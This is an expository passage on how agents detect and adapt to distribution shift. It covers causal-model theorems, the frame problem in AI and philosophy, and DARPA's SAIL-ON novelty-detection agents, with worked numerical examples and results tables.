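Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who sorts patients by risk. The doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes some side effects. The doctor cannot retrain there by making random decisions and watching what happens, so to sort these patients well, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms are related.

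An example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. Suppose a drug causes internal bleeding in 10% of patients, and a doctor who cannot see the bleeding must decide whether to flag the patients in a ward as high-risk. The doctor loses 1 point for each patient flagged and 5 points for each bleeding patient not flagged. The doctor should therefore flag the patients if more than 20% of them are bleeding.

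Now imagine wards that mix two interventions. A share q of the patients have simply taken the drug, and the rest have taken it and are certain to be bleeding. Someone tells the doctor the value of q.

| Share who have simply taken the drug (q) | Patients bleeding | Average cost of not flagging | Average cost of flagging | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10% | 0.50 | 1 | do not flag |
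| 0.95 | 14.5% | 0.73 | 1 | do not flag |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.95 | 1 | do not flag |
| 0.85 | 23.5% | 1.18 | 1 | flag |
| 0.00 | 100% | 5.00 | 1 | flag |

The best decision changes at q = 8/9, where exactly 20% of the patients are bleeding. An observer who knows how bad each outcome is, but not the drug's effects, can find this point by trying many values of q and recording what the doctor decides. If p is the unknown rate of bleeding among patients who have simply taken the drug, then 1 − (1 − p) × 8/9 = 0.2, so p = 0.1, and the observer has learned how often the drug causes bleeding without examining a patient.

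The observer can then repeat this with wards where nobody has taken the drug. If the switch comes at a different point, the drug affects bleeding, and the diagram needs an arrow from the drug to bleeding. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the score and works back through their causes.

The estimate is less precise when the doctor is imperfect. If the doctor's regret may be as high as 0.1, the switch could come anywhere between about q = 0.87 and q = 0.91, and the observer can conclude only that the drug causes bleeding in 7.7% to 12.2% of patients. If 8% of patients would bleed without the drug, the observer might not be able to tell whether the drug affects bleeding at all. The second theorem therefore allows the recovered diagram to omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden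 variables, and showed that it can recover causal models from decisions in practice.

### The shift as an input

In the theorem, the agent's policy has the form

π(d | pa_D, σ)

which is the probability of decision d given the agent's ordinary observations, pa_D, and the shift, σ. The doctor thus receives the shift in the same way as a patient's blood pressure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* keeps this arrangement and calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal for every shift. An agent could earn that description without ever noticing a change.

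The agent still has to work out the consequences of the change, because σ describes only the change itself. When the doctor is told that the patients have taken the drug, he or she has to know that this means 10% of them are bleeding, and that 10% is too few to justify flagging them.

Richens and Everitt chose known shifts because adapting to them is strictly easier than adapting to unknown ones. They argue that the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does. If an agent keeps its regret low without being told the shift, it could also do so when given a description of the shift, by ignoring the description. It would then satisfy the conditions of the theorem, so it must have a causal model. The same holds for an agent that estimates the shift itself and acts on that estimate.

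This argument is valid, but an agent will find it hard to keep its regret low if it isn't told about the shift. If nothing about the patients shows which ward they are in, an uninformed doctor has to make the same decision at q = 1 and at q = 0, and that decision will be wrong in one of the two cases. Richens and Everitt's second assumption guarantees that such conflicts exist. An uninformed agent can therefore keep its regret low across all shifts only if something it observes reveals the shift. If it needs time to gather that evidence, the theorem applies to the policy it eventually adopts, not to the mistakes it makes before then.

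The theorem therefore gives a minimum requirement for robustness to unknown shifts. An agent needs a good causal model, but even with a perfect one it may fail because it never finds out that anything has changed.

### Changes the theorem does not cover

The theorem keeps the list of variables fixed, but it can still cover some changes whose causes are not on the list, because mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over the listed variables. Suppose a new infection reaches the ward and only makes more patients bleed. The doctor's model has no variable for the infection, but the effect is the same as an intervention on bleeding, so a doctor who learned of the higher rate could respond correctly. If the infection also damaged patients' hearing and the model had no variable for hearing, no intervention on the existing variables would represent that harm. The agent would need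 a new variable, and the theorem does not address how it might acquire one.

Richens and Everitt also exclude changes to the goal and changes in how cases are selected, such as a ward starting to admit only patients for whom other treatments have failed.

They assume, too, that the agent's decisions do not alter the environment in a way that affects the score. Sorting patients by risk fits this assumption, but steering a robot does not, and neither do most tasks in control or reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the restriction, since its main purpose was to simplify the proofs. In 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions in which actions do alter the environment. Their agent still receives the shift as an input, according to Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*

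### New goals in an unchanged world

In another theorem, the agent's actions can alter the environment, but the agent faces new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can see the whole state of its environment and get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.

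The agent's goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of δ if it achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, one can recover an estimate of it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

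When P = 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 0.105 for an agent that can handle goals with 51 sub-goals, and 0.053 for one that can handle 201. Raising the failure rate to 50% increases the second bound only to 0.071, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must contain a fairly accurate model of its world.

The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to the other. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. The robot will push the door ten times, and it must choose whether to aim for at most r openings or more than r. A competent robot aims for "more than r" when r is 2 and for "at most r" when r is 3. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

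The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. In their experiments, though, they recovered a good model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that the agent sees only in part. It also adds the caveat that the goals in the original proof only require the agent to judge which of two events is more likely, not to move around intelligently.

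Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, so an agent that can carry out any instruction in a familiar setting may still fail when the setting changes. Suppose two features of a room, X and Y, always change together, and X causes Y. An agent that knows how its actions affect both can plan perfectly for any goal, even if it believes that Y causes X. But it will go wrong when something from outside changes Y alone.

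They also conclude that in open environments where nobody can learn an adequate model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning while operating.

### When nobody describes the shift

An uninformed agent may receive no sign of a shift until it acts. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera showing which side it is on. After the shift, it starts on the right with probability 0.7, and the camera shows a mirror image. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so watching for longer would not reveal the shift. But as soon as the agent moves, the picture moves the wrong way.

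When there is evidence about the shift, an agent can use it to update its beliefs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) present a method that tracks uncertainty about the state and the shift together. They prove that the extra uncertainty preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on, so those methods still work.

A doctor who isn't told which drug the patients have taken can lose points while working it out. Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that they have taken the original drug, which makes 10% of them bleed, or a second drug, which makes 40% bleed. The average of the two rates is 25%, so the doctor should start by flagging patients. If the first patient was not bleeding, the estimate falls to 22%. After a second such patient it falls to 19%, and the doctor should stop flagging. If the ward was on the original drug all along, a doctor who knew this would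 have flagged no one and avoided losing half a point on each of the first two patients.

As in the alarm example, this works only if the list includes the true cause from the start. Ceriscioli and Mohan's agent also needs a causal model and a set of possible shifts before it begins.

Yamin and colleagues ask what any successful agent must remember if it has only its own experience to go on, rather than proposing a method. For example, a robot might work in two buildings with junctions that look the same, but the exit is to the left in one building and to the right in the other. If the robot's memory were the same at both junctions, it would behave the same way at both and go the wrong way in one building. If it does well in both buildings, its memory must already differ by the time it reaches the junction.

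Their theorem puts a number on the difference, using a scale that runs from 0 if the robot's possible memories are equally likely in both buildings to 1 if they never overlap. The difference is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, with one term for each building:

η = ε / (ρ × γᵗ × g)

Here ε is how far the robot falls short of the best possible score, g is the number of points a wrong turn loses, and ρ is the lowest probability with which any sufficiently good policy reaches the junction. The factor γᵗ gives later events less weight. Suppose good policies always reach the junction, events there count for 0.9 of their full value, a wrong turn loses 1 point, and the robot falls 0.09 points short of the best score. Each η is then 0.1, and the difference is at least 0.8.

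The theorem covers what the robot must remember, but not how it gets the information. If the two buildings gave no clue before the junction, no robot could do well in both. The building stays the same throughout each attempt, so the robot has to work out which building it is in but never has to notice a change partway through.

The robot's memory also doesn't have to separate two buildings that differ only in ways that never affect the best action. Yamin and colleagues can identify such pairs because they define them by the best actions in each building. A robot that has just noticed something unfamiliar doesn't yet know the best actions, so it has to judge in some other way whether the difference matters.

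## The frame problem: deciding which changes matter

An agent that noticed every difference in its surroundings would still have to decide which ones to act on. In a kitchen, the light fades, a tap drips and someone moves a cup, and a cook can ignore nearly all of it. The agent would also have to work out what each change affects. Moving a wagon also moves whatever is on it, but doesn't change the colour of the walls.

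Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. The name covers a technical problem in logic, which they have largely solved, and a broader problem about relevance, which philosophers still debate.

### What an action leaves unchanged

The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the technical problem in 1969. They wanted programs to reason about actions in formal logic, and one of their examples was a person who looks up a number in a telephone book and then dials it. They could not prove that the call would succeed until they added the premise that the person would still have a telephone after looking up the number.

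Murray Shanahan gives a simpler example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Frame Problem*. Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. It also needs rules called frame axioms, which state that moving doesn't affect colour and painting doesn't affect position. With M actions and N properties, it needs almost M × N frame axioms. For example, if there are 100 actions and 1,000 properties, and each action changes five properties, the program needs 500 rules for the changes and 99,500 frame axioms.

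The obvious remedy is to assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence of change. Some early planning programs assumed that an action changes only what its definition mentions. Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), points out that a robot working this way could carry a plate of turkey to the table and believe the turkey was still in the kitchen.

Ordinary logic cannot express a default that has open-ended exceptions, because a new premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. People, however, often drop a conclusion when they learn something new. McCarthy's example was a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat for two. Proposing to walk to a bridge misses the point, because people assume there is no bridge unless the puzzle mentions one. If someone then mentions a bridge, they drop the assumption. Logicians developed "non-monotonic" logics to allow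 new information to cancel conclusions in this way.

These logics can still give the wrong answer. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. The logic should conclude that the victim dies, but if it only minimizes exceptions, it also permits a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Each story contains one exception to the rule that things stay as they are, so minimizing exceptions doesn't rule out the wrong one.

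Researchers have since found several adequate solutions, and Shanahan considers the technical problem more or less solved. These solutions let a program infer what stays the same, provided people have told it what each action changes.

### Dennett's three robots

Dennett illustrates the broader problem with a story about robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb.

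The robot R1 pulls a wagon carrying a battery out of the room. R1 knows that a bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along with the battery.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before carrying it out. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

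The designers decide that their next robot, R2D1, must ignore irrelevant consequences. It labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant, and the bomb goes off while the robot is still adding to its list of thousands to ignore.

R2D1 fails because it has to consider each consequence before labeling it irrelevant. Marvin Minsky had noticed the same difficulty in logic. If a programmer adds rules about relevance, the program still derives all its earlier conclusions, along with new statements that many of them are irrelevant. Dennett concludes that a robot has to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first.

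More knowledge would not save R1D1. Dennett imagines that it knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the fact about the bomb in time. The causal theorems discussed above do not limit how long an agent may take to work out its policy, so an agent could have all the causal knowledge they require and still lack the time to use it.

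Relevance also affects what an agent can notice. Someone getting a midnight snack would be startled to find the beer glass glued down. A robot could be surprised only if it had expected the glass to come off the shelf, and people have countless such expectations that they never list.

After each explosion, it is the designers who notice the failure, diagnose it and build a new robot. Dennett makes a similar complaint about real programs that relied on "scripts", or stereotyped descriptions of familiar situations. These programs did well when events followed a script or a variation their designers had anticipated. Otherwise they could not recover, and the designers had to add a provision for the new case.

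### Fodor's claim that anything may be relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no designer could give a robot a complete list of what matters for each kind of task, because any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. He compared this to science, where evidence for a theory can come from an unexpected field. A robot making tea can normally ignore its beliefs about roadworks, but they become relevant if the roadworks have cut off the water. Whether that has happened may depend on where the pipes run, which the robot could also normally ignore.

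Fodor called this kind of reasoning "informationally unencapsulated", meaning that the information it may need can't be limited in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered this a fundamental barrier to explaining such reasoning as computation. He called the robot's difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Fast search does not solve the problem of deciding what matters. Shanahan observes that a search engine can, in a fraction of a second, find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. But someone first has to realise that they are worth looking up.

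Fodor also challenged the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching off the refrigerator changes every particle in the universe, since none of them is a fridgeon any more. Nobody wants a robot to track fridgeons, but to leave them out, its designers have to decide which properties are worth tracking, and how much has changed depends on that decision.

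### Making do with imperfect relevance

Many AI programs follow a strategy that McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates its beliefs about the cup and the cupboard and leaves all its other beliefs alone. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot is now wrong about where the spoon is, but this does no harm until someone needs the spoon. McDermott pointed out that people miss consequences too, for example when they are learning chess.

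Fodor replied that deciding where to limit what a robot considers is the original problem. This is a good reply to designers who have to write the limit down, but it is less convincing against a system that learns from its mistakes where to stop, since nobody has to state the rule. However, a limit learned from past cases is reliable only for cases that resemble them, so the system may still stop too early or too late in an unforeseen situation.

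Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that many specialist processes in the brain work in parallel, and that a "global workspace" brings together the contributions that are relevant at the moment, so no single part of the brain has to decide what is relevant. A process that watches for danger could bring up the bomb while others deal with the wagon and the door. *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, objects that Shanahan and Baars underrate the task, because the set of facts a robot might have to sort through is infinite, not merely large. This is a problem for a robot like R1D1, which derives facts and then sorts them, but specialists that respond only to their own cues would never derive most of these facts. Shanahan and Baars would have more difficulty explaining how a brain could notice a danger that no specialist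 recognises.

### Living and embodied systems

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longstanding critic of AI, argued that rules about relevance lead to an infinite regress. A rule might specify which facts matter when a robot is making tea, but the robot must first recognise that it is in that situation. It can recognise the situation only by its relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context that the robot must also recognise.

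Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger, who held that people mostly deal with things by using them, without consulting a mental description of them. Someone who knows a kitchen well reaches for the kettle without first selecting it from a list of objects. Physics World quotes Dreyfus's claim that AI built on this view "shows why [the frame problem] doesn't occur".

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the frame problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what matters in a particular context. He saw promise in robots of the kind Rodney Brooks built, which react directly to their surroundings. Dreyfus objected that Brooks's robots respond only to fixed features of the environment. If so, their builders had already decided what was relevant. But according to Shanahan, Dreyfus's own account does not explain how people work out what is relevant when they have to step back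 from familiar activity.

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke calls the process of picking out what matters "relevance realization". In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and colleagues argue that all organisms, even bacteria, do this and that no algorithm can fully capture it. An organism has to keep itself alive, so things matter to it before it does any reasoning. In their view, an algorithm can start only once someone has turned an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem.

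This argument is more persuasive about where goals come from than about how a system pursues them. People chose the costs in the alarm example, but given those costs, a new sensor is relevant to the agent and the machine's colour is not, even though the agent isn't alive. Whoever sets a system's goals partly decides what is relevant to it, but the system may still be able to work out the rest.

### Novelty to the world, the observations and the agent

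Once an agent has a goal, researchers can define a change's relevance by how much it hinders the agent in reaching that goal. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) combines this idea with definitions of novelty.

The world is in some state w, but the agent receives only an observation x = P(w), where P stands for its sensors and any processing that happens outside the agent. An outside observer keeps a record, E, of all the states that the agent has encountered. Two measures, D_w and D_o, give the difference between a pair of states in the world and in the observations. A new state w′ can then be novel in three senses:

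- It is a world novelty if D_w(w, w′) is greater than a threshold δ_w for every w in the record E.
- It is an observation novelty if D_o(w, w′) is greater than a threshold δ_o for every w in E.
- It is an agent novelty if the agent cannot match the observation to any state it recognises, or assigns it to a special category for novel inputs.

Suppose the alarm agent sees only whether the alarm sounds. The definitions apply to it as follows:

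| What happens | Novel in the world? | Novel in the observations? | Novel to the agent? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new sensor doubles the alarms, and the agent flags a change | yes | yes | yes | unanimous |
| A new sensor doubles the alarms, but the agent keeps no count | yes | yes | no | ignored |
| Someone repaints the machine | yes | no | no | imperceptible, managed |
| The alarm starts sounding at random, still in 27% of periods | yes | no | no | imperceptible, nuisance |
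| Alarms bunch together by chance, and the agent flags a change | no | no | yes | faux |

A "managed" novelty causes almost no regret, and repainting the machine causes none. Goel and colleagues would call such a change a nuisance, but Boult and colleagues use the term for a novelty where regret calculated from the true state of the world differs significantly from regret calculated from the observations. For example, when the random alarm sounds, stopping the machine loses 1 point, while running on would lose only 0.4 on average because the probability of a fault is just 10%. An agent that keeps stopping loses about 0.16 points per period compared with one that knows the truth. But no agent that saw only the alarms could do better, so its regret based on the observations is zero.

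Boult and colleagues tested their ideas on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent sees how the cart and pole are moving, but not the strength of gravity or the length of the pole. They took a near-optimal agent that predicts the effect of each push, and changed the simulation without letting the agent adapt. When gravity or the pole's length changed within reasonable limits, the agent's assumptions were false, but it balanced the pole just as well. When a horizontal force acted on the cart, performance fell because the force changed which push was best. An agent that investigated every failed prediction would have wasted effort on the change in gravity.

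The theory gives the agent no way to tell such cases apart beforehand. Boult and colleagues note that regret is available only after the agent has acted, and warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task. But someone has to choose the measures of difference. Just as fridgeons disappear if nobody counts them, repainting the machine is no longer a novelty if D_w ignores colour.

The original theory also left out random variation. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, counted an agent as unaffected by a change if its regret stayed within two standard deviations of a baseline agent's average in the normal world. Their own agent used 64 measures, including positions, speeds and prediction errors, to compare its experience with its training. It could detect changes its builders did not know about, but only if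 those changes affected something the builders had chosen to measure. It received numbers and no images, so it could not have detected a change in the cart's colour.

### Whether language models escape the problem

Dennett and Fodor were criticising systems that check a database of separate sentences after every event, using rules about relevance that people wrote. Language models have neither the database nor the rules. Most use attention, which updates the representation of each word with information from other words, giving more weight to those that matter in the context. Training sets how the model calculates these weights. When a description mentions a bomb and a wagon, the model can connect them without listing the consequences of moving the wagon.

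*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) credits language models with a vast store of common-sense causal knowledge, and one could argue that this is enough to solve the frame problem for everyday purposes, such as keeping the turkey on the plate. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests models by posing the frame problem to them in an ordinary-language prompt. A good answer would be weak evidence that a model can solve the problem, because whoever writes the prompt has already chosen which facts to mention, and its training data may include Dennett's story.

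Sceptics doubt that the models understand the situations they describe. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the models have only patterns of words, with no facts and no model of the world. It says the models appear to know facts because the patterns come from conversations between people who shared knowledge of them. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* similarly describes the models' explanations as an increasingly convincing imitation of human reasoning, and adds that even the best models have trouble with specialised or complex cases.

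A language model may be able to pick out what matters even if it does so by imitation. Dennett suggests judging an agent's intelligence by asking what it would have done if things had been different, for instance if it had been told that the turkey was poisoned. A model that changes its plans appropriately across enough such cases passes this test, whatever mechanism it uses. Dennett called a mechanism that works but resembles nothing in biology a "cognitive wheel". The claim that language models have no world model is also open to challenge. If a language model could reliably achieve long sequences of goals in some environment, the theorem of Richens and colleagues would imply, under its assumptions, that the language model contained a fairly accurate model of that environment.

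A stronger objection is that language models move part of the problem elsewhere, some of it into the training data. A model can learn that roadworks affect the water supply because people have written about it, but it has less information to rely on when a connection is new.

Another part of the frame problem becomes the choice of what the model reads. Attention covers only the text the model is given, and in the standard design, doubling the length of that text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model therefore cannot read everything that might matter, so a user, the harness or the model itself has to choose which files to open and which messages to keep. A language model controlling a robot may well avoid R1's mistake if its description of the room mentions the bomb, but something still has to select what goes into that description from everything the robot's cameras record.

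A model may not use relevant information even when it is in the text. Some agents did not open Engländer and colleagues' solution file. This is some evidence against the claim that attention has solved the frame problem, though the agents may have ignored the file for other reasons.

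## DARPA's open-world agents: changes hidden from the builders

Researchers who choose the change they test an agent on may unintentionally prepare the agent for it. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, point out that the same people have often designed both the agent and its test, so nothing in the test is unanticipated. From 2019 to 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a programme in which some teams built agents and other teams invented changes and kept them secret from the builders. This applied Chollet's requirement that a situation be new to a system's developers as well as to the system.

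The programme was called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). The agents described here combined planners, rules and fairly small learned models, and none was a language-model agent. Their scores are out of date and provide little evidence of what current systems can do. The experiments are still useful because they scored noticing and recovery separately.

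### Langley's challenge

Langley drew on DARPA's plans to describe the problem in 2019. An agent starts with expertise that works in some range of environments. A sudden, unannounced change then makes it perform worse, and it gets only limited experience of the new conditions. It must work out when the change happened and how to revise its expertise to perform acceptably again. Langley called agents that could do this "radically autonomous".

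The limit on experience rules out the most obvious method, reinforcement learning over millions of attempts. That can work for a game, but an underwater vehicle in a strange current doesn't get that many tries. Relearning everything would also be wasteful, because most of the vehicle's knowledge is still true. Langley assumed that a change would last long enough to be worth learning about, and that the agent could repair its knowledge before the next change.

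His agent has one part that pursues the goal and three others that notice a problem, diagnose it and repair the faulty piece of knowledge. To test such an agent, he suggested plotting its performance over time and marking each point where the experimenters change something. The curve should drop at each mark and climb again as the agent adapts. He also wanted experimenters to measure how long the agent takes to detect a change separately from how fast it improves afterwards, so that they could tell which part was failing.

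Langley also made some predictions, including that a global change, such as thicker water, would do more harm than a local one, but that agents would recover from it sooner because they would see more evidence of it.

### How SAIL-ON hid the changes

DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, separated by what it called a firewall. The evaluation teams built generators that could alter Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, the pole-balancing task CartPole, and image and human activity recognition tasks. Each agent had to work in several of these domains, which made it harder to design an agent around the likely changes to a single game.

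In a typical trial, an agent already trained on ordinary examples receives a further series of them. At some point the evaluators introduce a change without telling the agent, and the change lasts until the end of the trial. The agent has to report that something has changed and keep doing its task. A baseline agent, which is good at the task but has no means of handling novelty, goes through the same series. The evaluators repeat the trial many times, introducing the change at different points.

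By the end of the programme, agents had to handle eight types of change in three domains and a separate military one. Holder, Langley and colleagues illustrate the types with chess:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
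| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | Winning requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Some of these would force a player to rethink the game. A slower opponent probably calls for no response at all.

### Scoring detection and recovery

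Three measures cover detection. The first is the share of trials in which the agent reports a change only after it happens. The second is the share with a false alarm, meaning a report before any change. The third is the average delay between the change and the report, counted only in correctly detected trials.

Recovery has two main measures:

reaction performance = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before it

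task improvement = agent's score after the change / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline agent correctly recognises 70% of a person's activities, and a change cuts this to 42%. A second agent, built to handle novelty, averages 64% after the same change. Its reaction performance is 64/70, or 0.91, which means it comes close to the baseline's accuracy before the change. Its task improvement is 64/(64 + 42), or 0.60, where 0.5 would mean it did no better than the baseline after the change.

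Reaction performance compares two different agents, so an agent that was better from the start can appear to have recovered from a change. If the second agent scored 77% all along and the change affected neither agent, its reaction performance would be 1.1 even though it had nothing to recover from. Its task improvement would be only 0.52, so it helps to read the two measures together. Neither measure requires the agent to have noticed anything.

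### OTACON: a lasting rise in surprise

*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, describes OTACON, an agent that works in a house fitted with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. It has to use the readings to tell which of 11 activities the resident is doing, such as cooking or sleeping. Each trial covers 200 days of data based on recordings from real homes, and a change comes between days 30 and 50. The evaluators did not describe the changes to OTACON's developers until the tests were over.

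OTACON consists of an ordinary activity classifier with a second system beside it, which works as follows:

1. Before the trial, it builds a statistical model of normal sensor data.
2. It gives each new observation x a surprise score, −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of x under the model. Using natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of 0.1 scores 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9.
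3. A change-point detector looks for a lasting shift in these scores, since a single odd reading may mean nothing.
4. If the probability of a shift passes a threshold, OTACON estimates when the shift began.
5. If the classifier's performance has suffered, OTACON replaces old training examples with ones from after that date and retrains the classifier at intervals.

OTACON therefore estimates when something changed but not what changed.

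The researchers ran 90 trials for each type of change. Converted from fractions into numbers of trials, the results were:

| Change | Correctly detected | False alarm | Missed | Average delay (days) | Task improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors start working | 15 | 0 | 75 | 103.0 | 0.506 |
| Resident's routine jumps months ahead | 85 | 3 | 2 | 13.5 | 0.534 |
| Data from a different resident | 81 | 2 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.590 |
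| Sensors in one room stop working | 15 | 1 | 74 | 95.2 | 0.507 |
| Visitors in the home | 82 | 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.602 |
| Cold makes motion sensors fire at random | 51 | 10 | 29 | 36.5 | 0.525 |
| Resident pretends to go out | 78 | 0 | 12 | 18.7 | 0.539 |
| Daily routine speeds up | 20 | 0 | 70 | 48.2 | 0.515 |

OTACON missed most of the changes in three rows, but these changes did little harm to its accuracy, so ignoring them was arguably correct. The detection scores don't show whether OTACON ignored such a change because it didn't matter or never detected it.

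Two standard detectors did worse than OTACON overall. The first tracks increases in the classifier's errors. These errors vary so much from day to day that the detector raised a false alarm in every trial at its default settings. After tuning, it still did so in 76% to 100% of trials, depending on the change. The second checks whether the distribution of each feature in the sensor data has changed. After tuning, it raised false alarms in 9% to 88% of trials, but it was correct in 90% of trials when detecting the effect of the cold, compared with 57% for OTACON.

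The results for pretended outings fit Langley's prediction about global changes. When the resident faked 18 outings a day instead of six, accuracy fell further at first but recovered in fewer days. Holder, Eaves and colleagues think the recovery was faster because OTACON had more examples to learn from.

Once OTACON reported a change, the test began to supply the correct activity for up to 50% of its observations. A comparison classifier had no change detector, but it received correct answers from the start and retrained every day. OTACON adapted about as well as this classifier on most of the changes, so an agent with a steady supply of correct answers could recover without noticing a change. Noticing was useful to OTACON because it started the supply of answers, but in a real home somebody would have to provide them.

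### HYDRA and WorldCloner: repairing a model of the world

An agent with an explicit model of its world can try to work out which part of the model has become false. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, whose planning model has a separate entry for each process. Its model of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs, has one entry for flight under gravity and another for collisions with blocks.

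HYDRA uses the model to plan its actions and predict their results. Monitors compare these predictions with the objects HYDRA detects, how the world changes and how well HYDRA is performing. If the differences are large enough, HYDRA searches possible changes to the model for a version that fits its observations better, and plans with that version from then on.

To illustrate the search with invented numbers, suppose the model sets gravity at 9.8 m/s² and launch speed at 14 m/s. Without air resistance, a bird fired at 45° over level ground should travel v²/g, or 20 metres, but it travels 25. Either reducing gravity to 7.84 m/s² or raising the launch speed to about 15.7 m/s in the model would account for the difference. Both kinds of change are on Mohan and colleagues' list of novelties for this game.

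For aiming, it makes no difference which repair HYDRA chooses. A bird's path is

y = x tan θ − g x² / (2v² cos² θ)

where x is the distance travelled, y the height and θ the launch angle. Gravity and speed appear only in the ratio g/v², which is 0.04 under both repairs, so an agent with the wrong diagnosis would still hit every stationary target. It would go wrong if its plan depended on how hard the bird hits, because a faster bird hits harder.

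Cases like this may help explain one of the programme's findings. In its last phase, SAIL-ON also required agents to describe the changes they met. Holder, Langley and colleagues report that teams developed ways to do this, but that the ability did not significantly improve adaptation. The alarm example shows that diagnosis can be essential, so the finding may depend on which changes the evaluators chose. Agents may also have found working responses by trial and error, without diagnosing the change.

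Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapted to certain types of change after only a few interactions with the environment. People can inspect its repairs because each one is an explicit edit, such as a new value for gravity.

WorldCloner, the 2023 agent that resumes learning after the same rule fails twice in a row, learns its world model's rules during training instead of receiving them from its designers. When a rule fails, it revises the rule and then practises both in the real environment and in situations the revised model generates, so it needs less real experience.

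Requiring two failures in a row makes such an agent less likely to relearn a sound rule because of an accidental failure. If a rule fails with probability p on each use, two consecutive failures will take (1 + p)/p² uses on average. A sound rule that fails by accident 5% of the time would trigger relearning about once every 420 uses, while a rule that has become completely false would trigger it after two. If a change makes the rule fail only half the time, the agent needs six uses on average to react.

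### The Tufts agent: exploring when a plan fails

Repairing a model works if a suitable edit exists and the agent can find it. Goel and colleagues at Tufts University built an agent that also explores. It has to make a pogo stick in a version of Minecraft by cutting wood, mining, trading and collecting rubber, while a rival competes for the same materials.

The agent predicts the result of each action and treats a wrong prediction as a sign of novelty. It does the same if it can't find a plan. Two learned detectors can supplement this, one for unusual images and one for unusual behaviour by other characters. Its response depends on what went wrong:

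- If something unfamiliar appears before it has made a plan, it spends a limited time investigating, for example by offering to trade with a new character.
- If the conditions for an action no longer hold, perhaps because a thief has taken the materials, it corrects its beliefs and makes a new plan.
- If an action has some of its expected effects but not others, it rewrites its description of the action and plans again.
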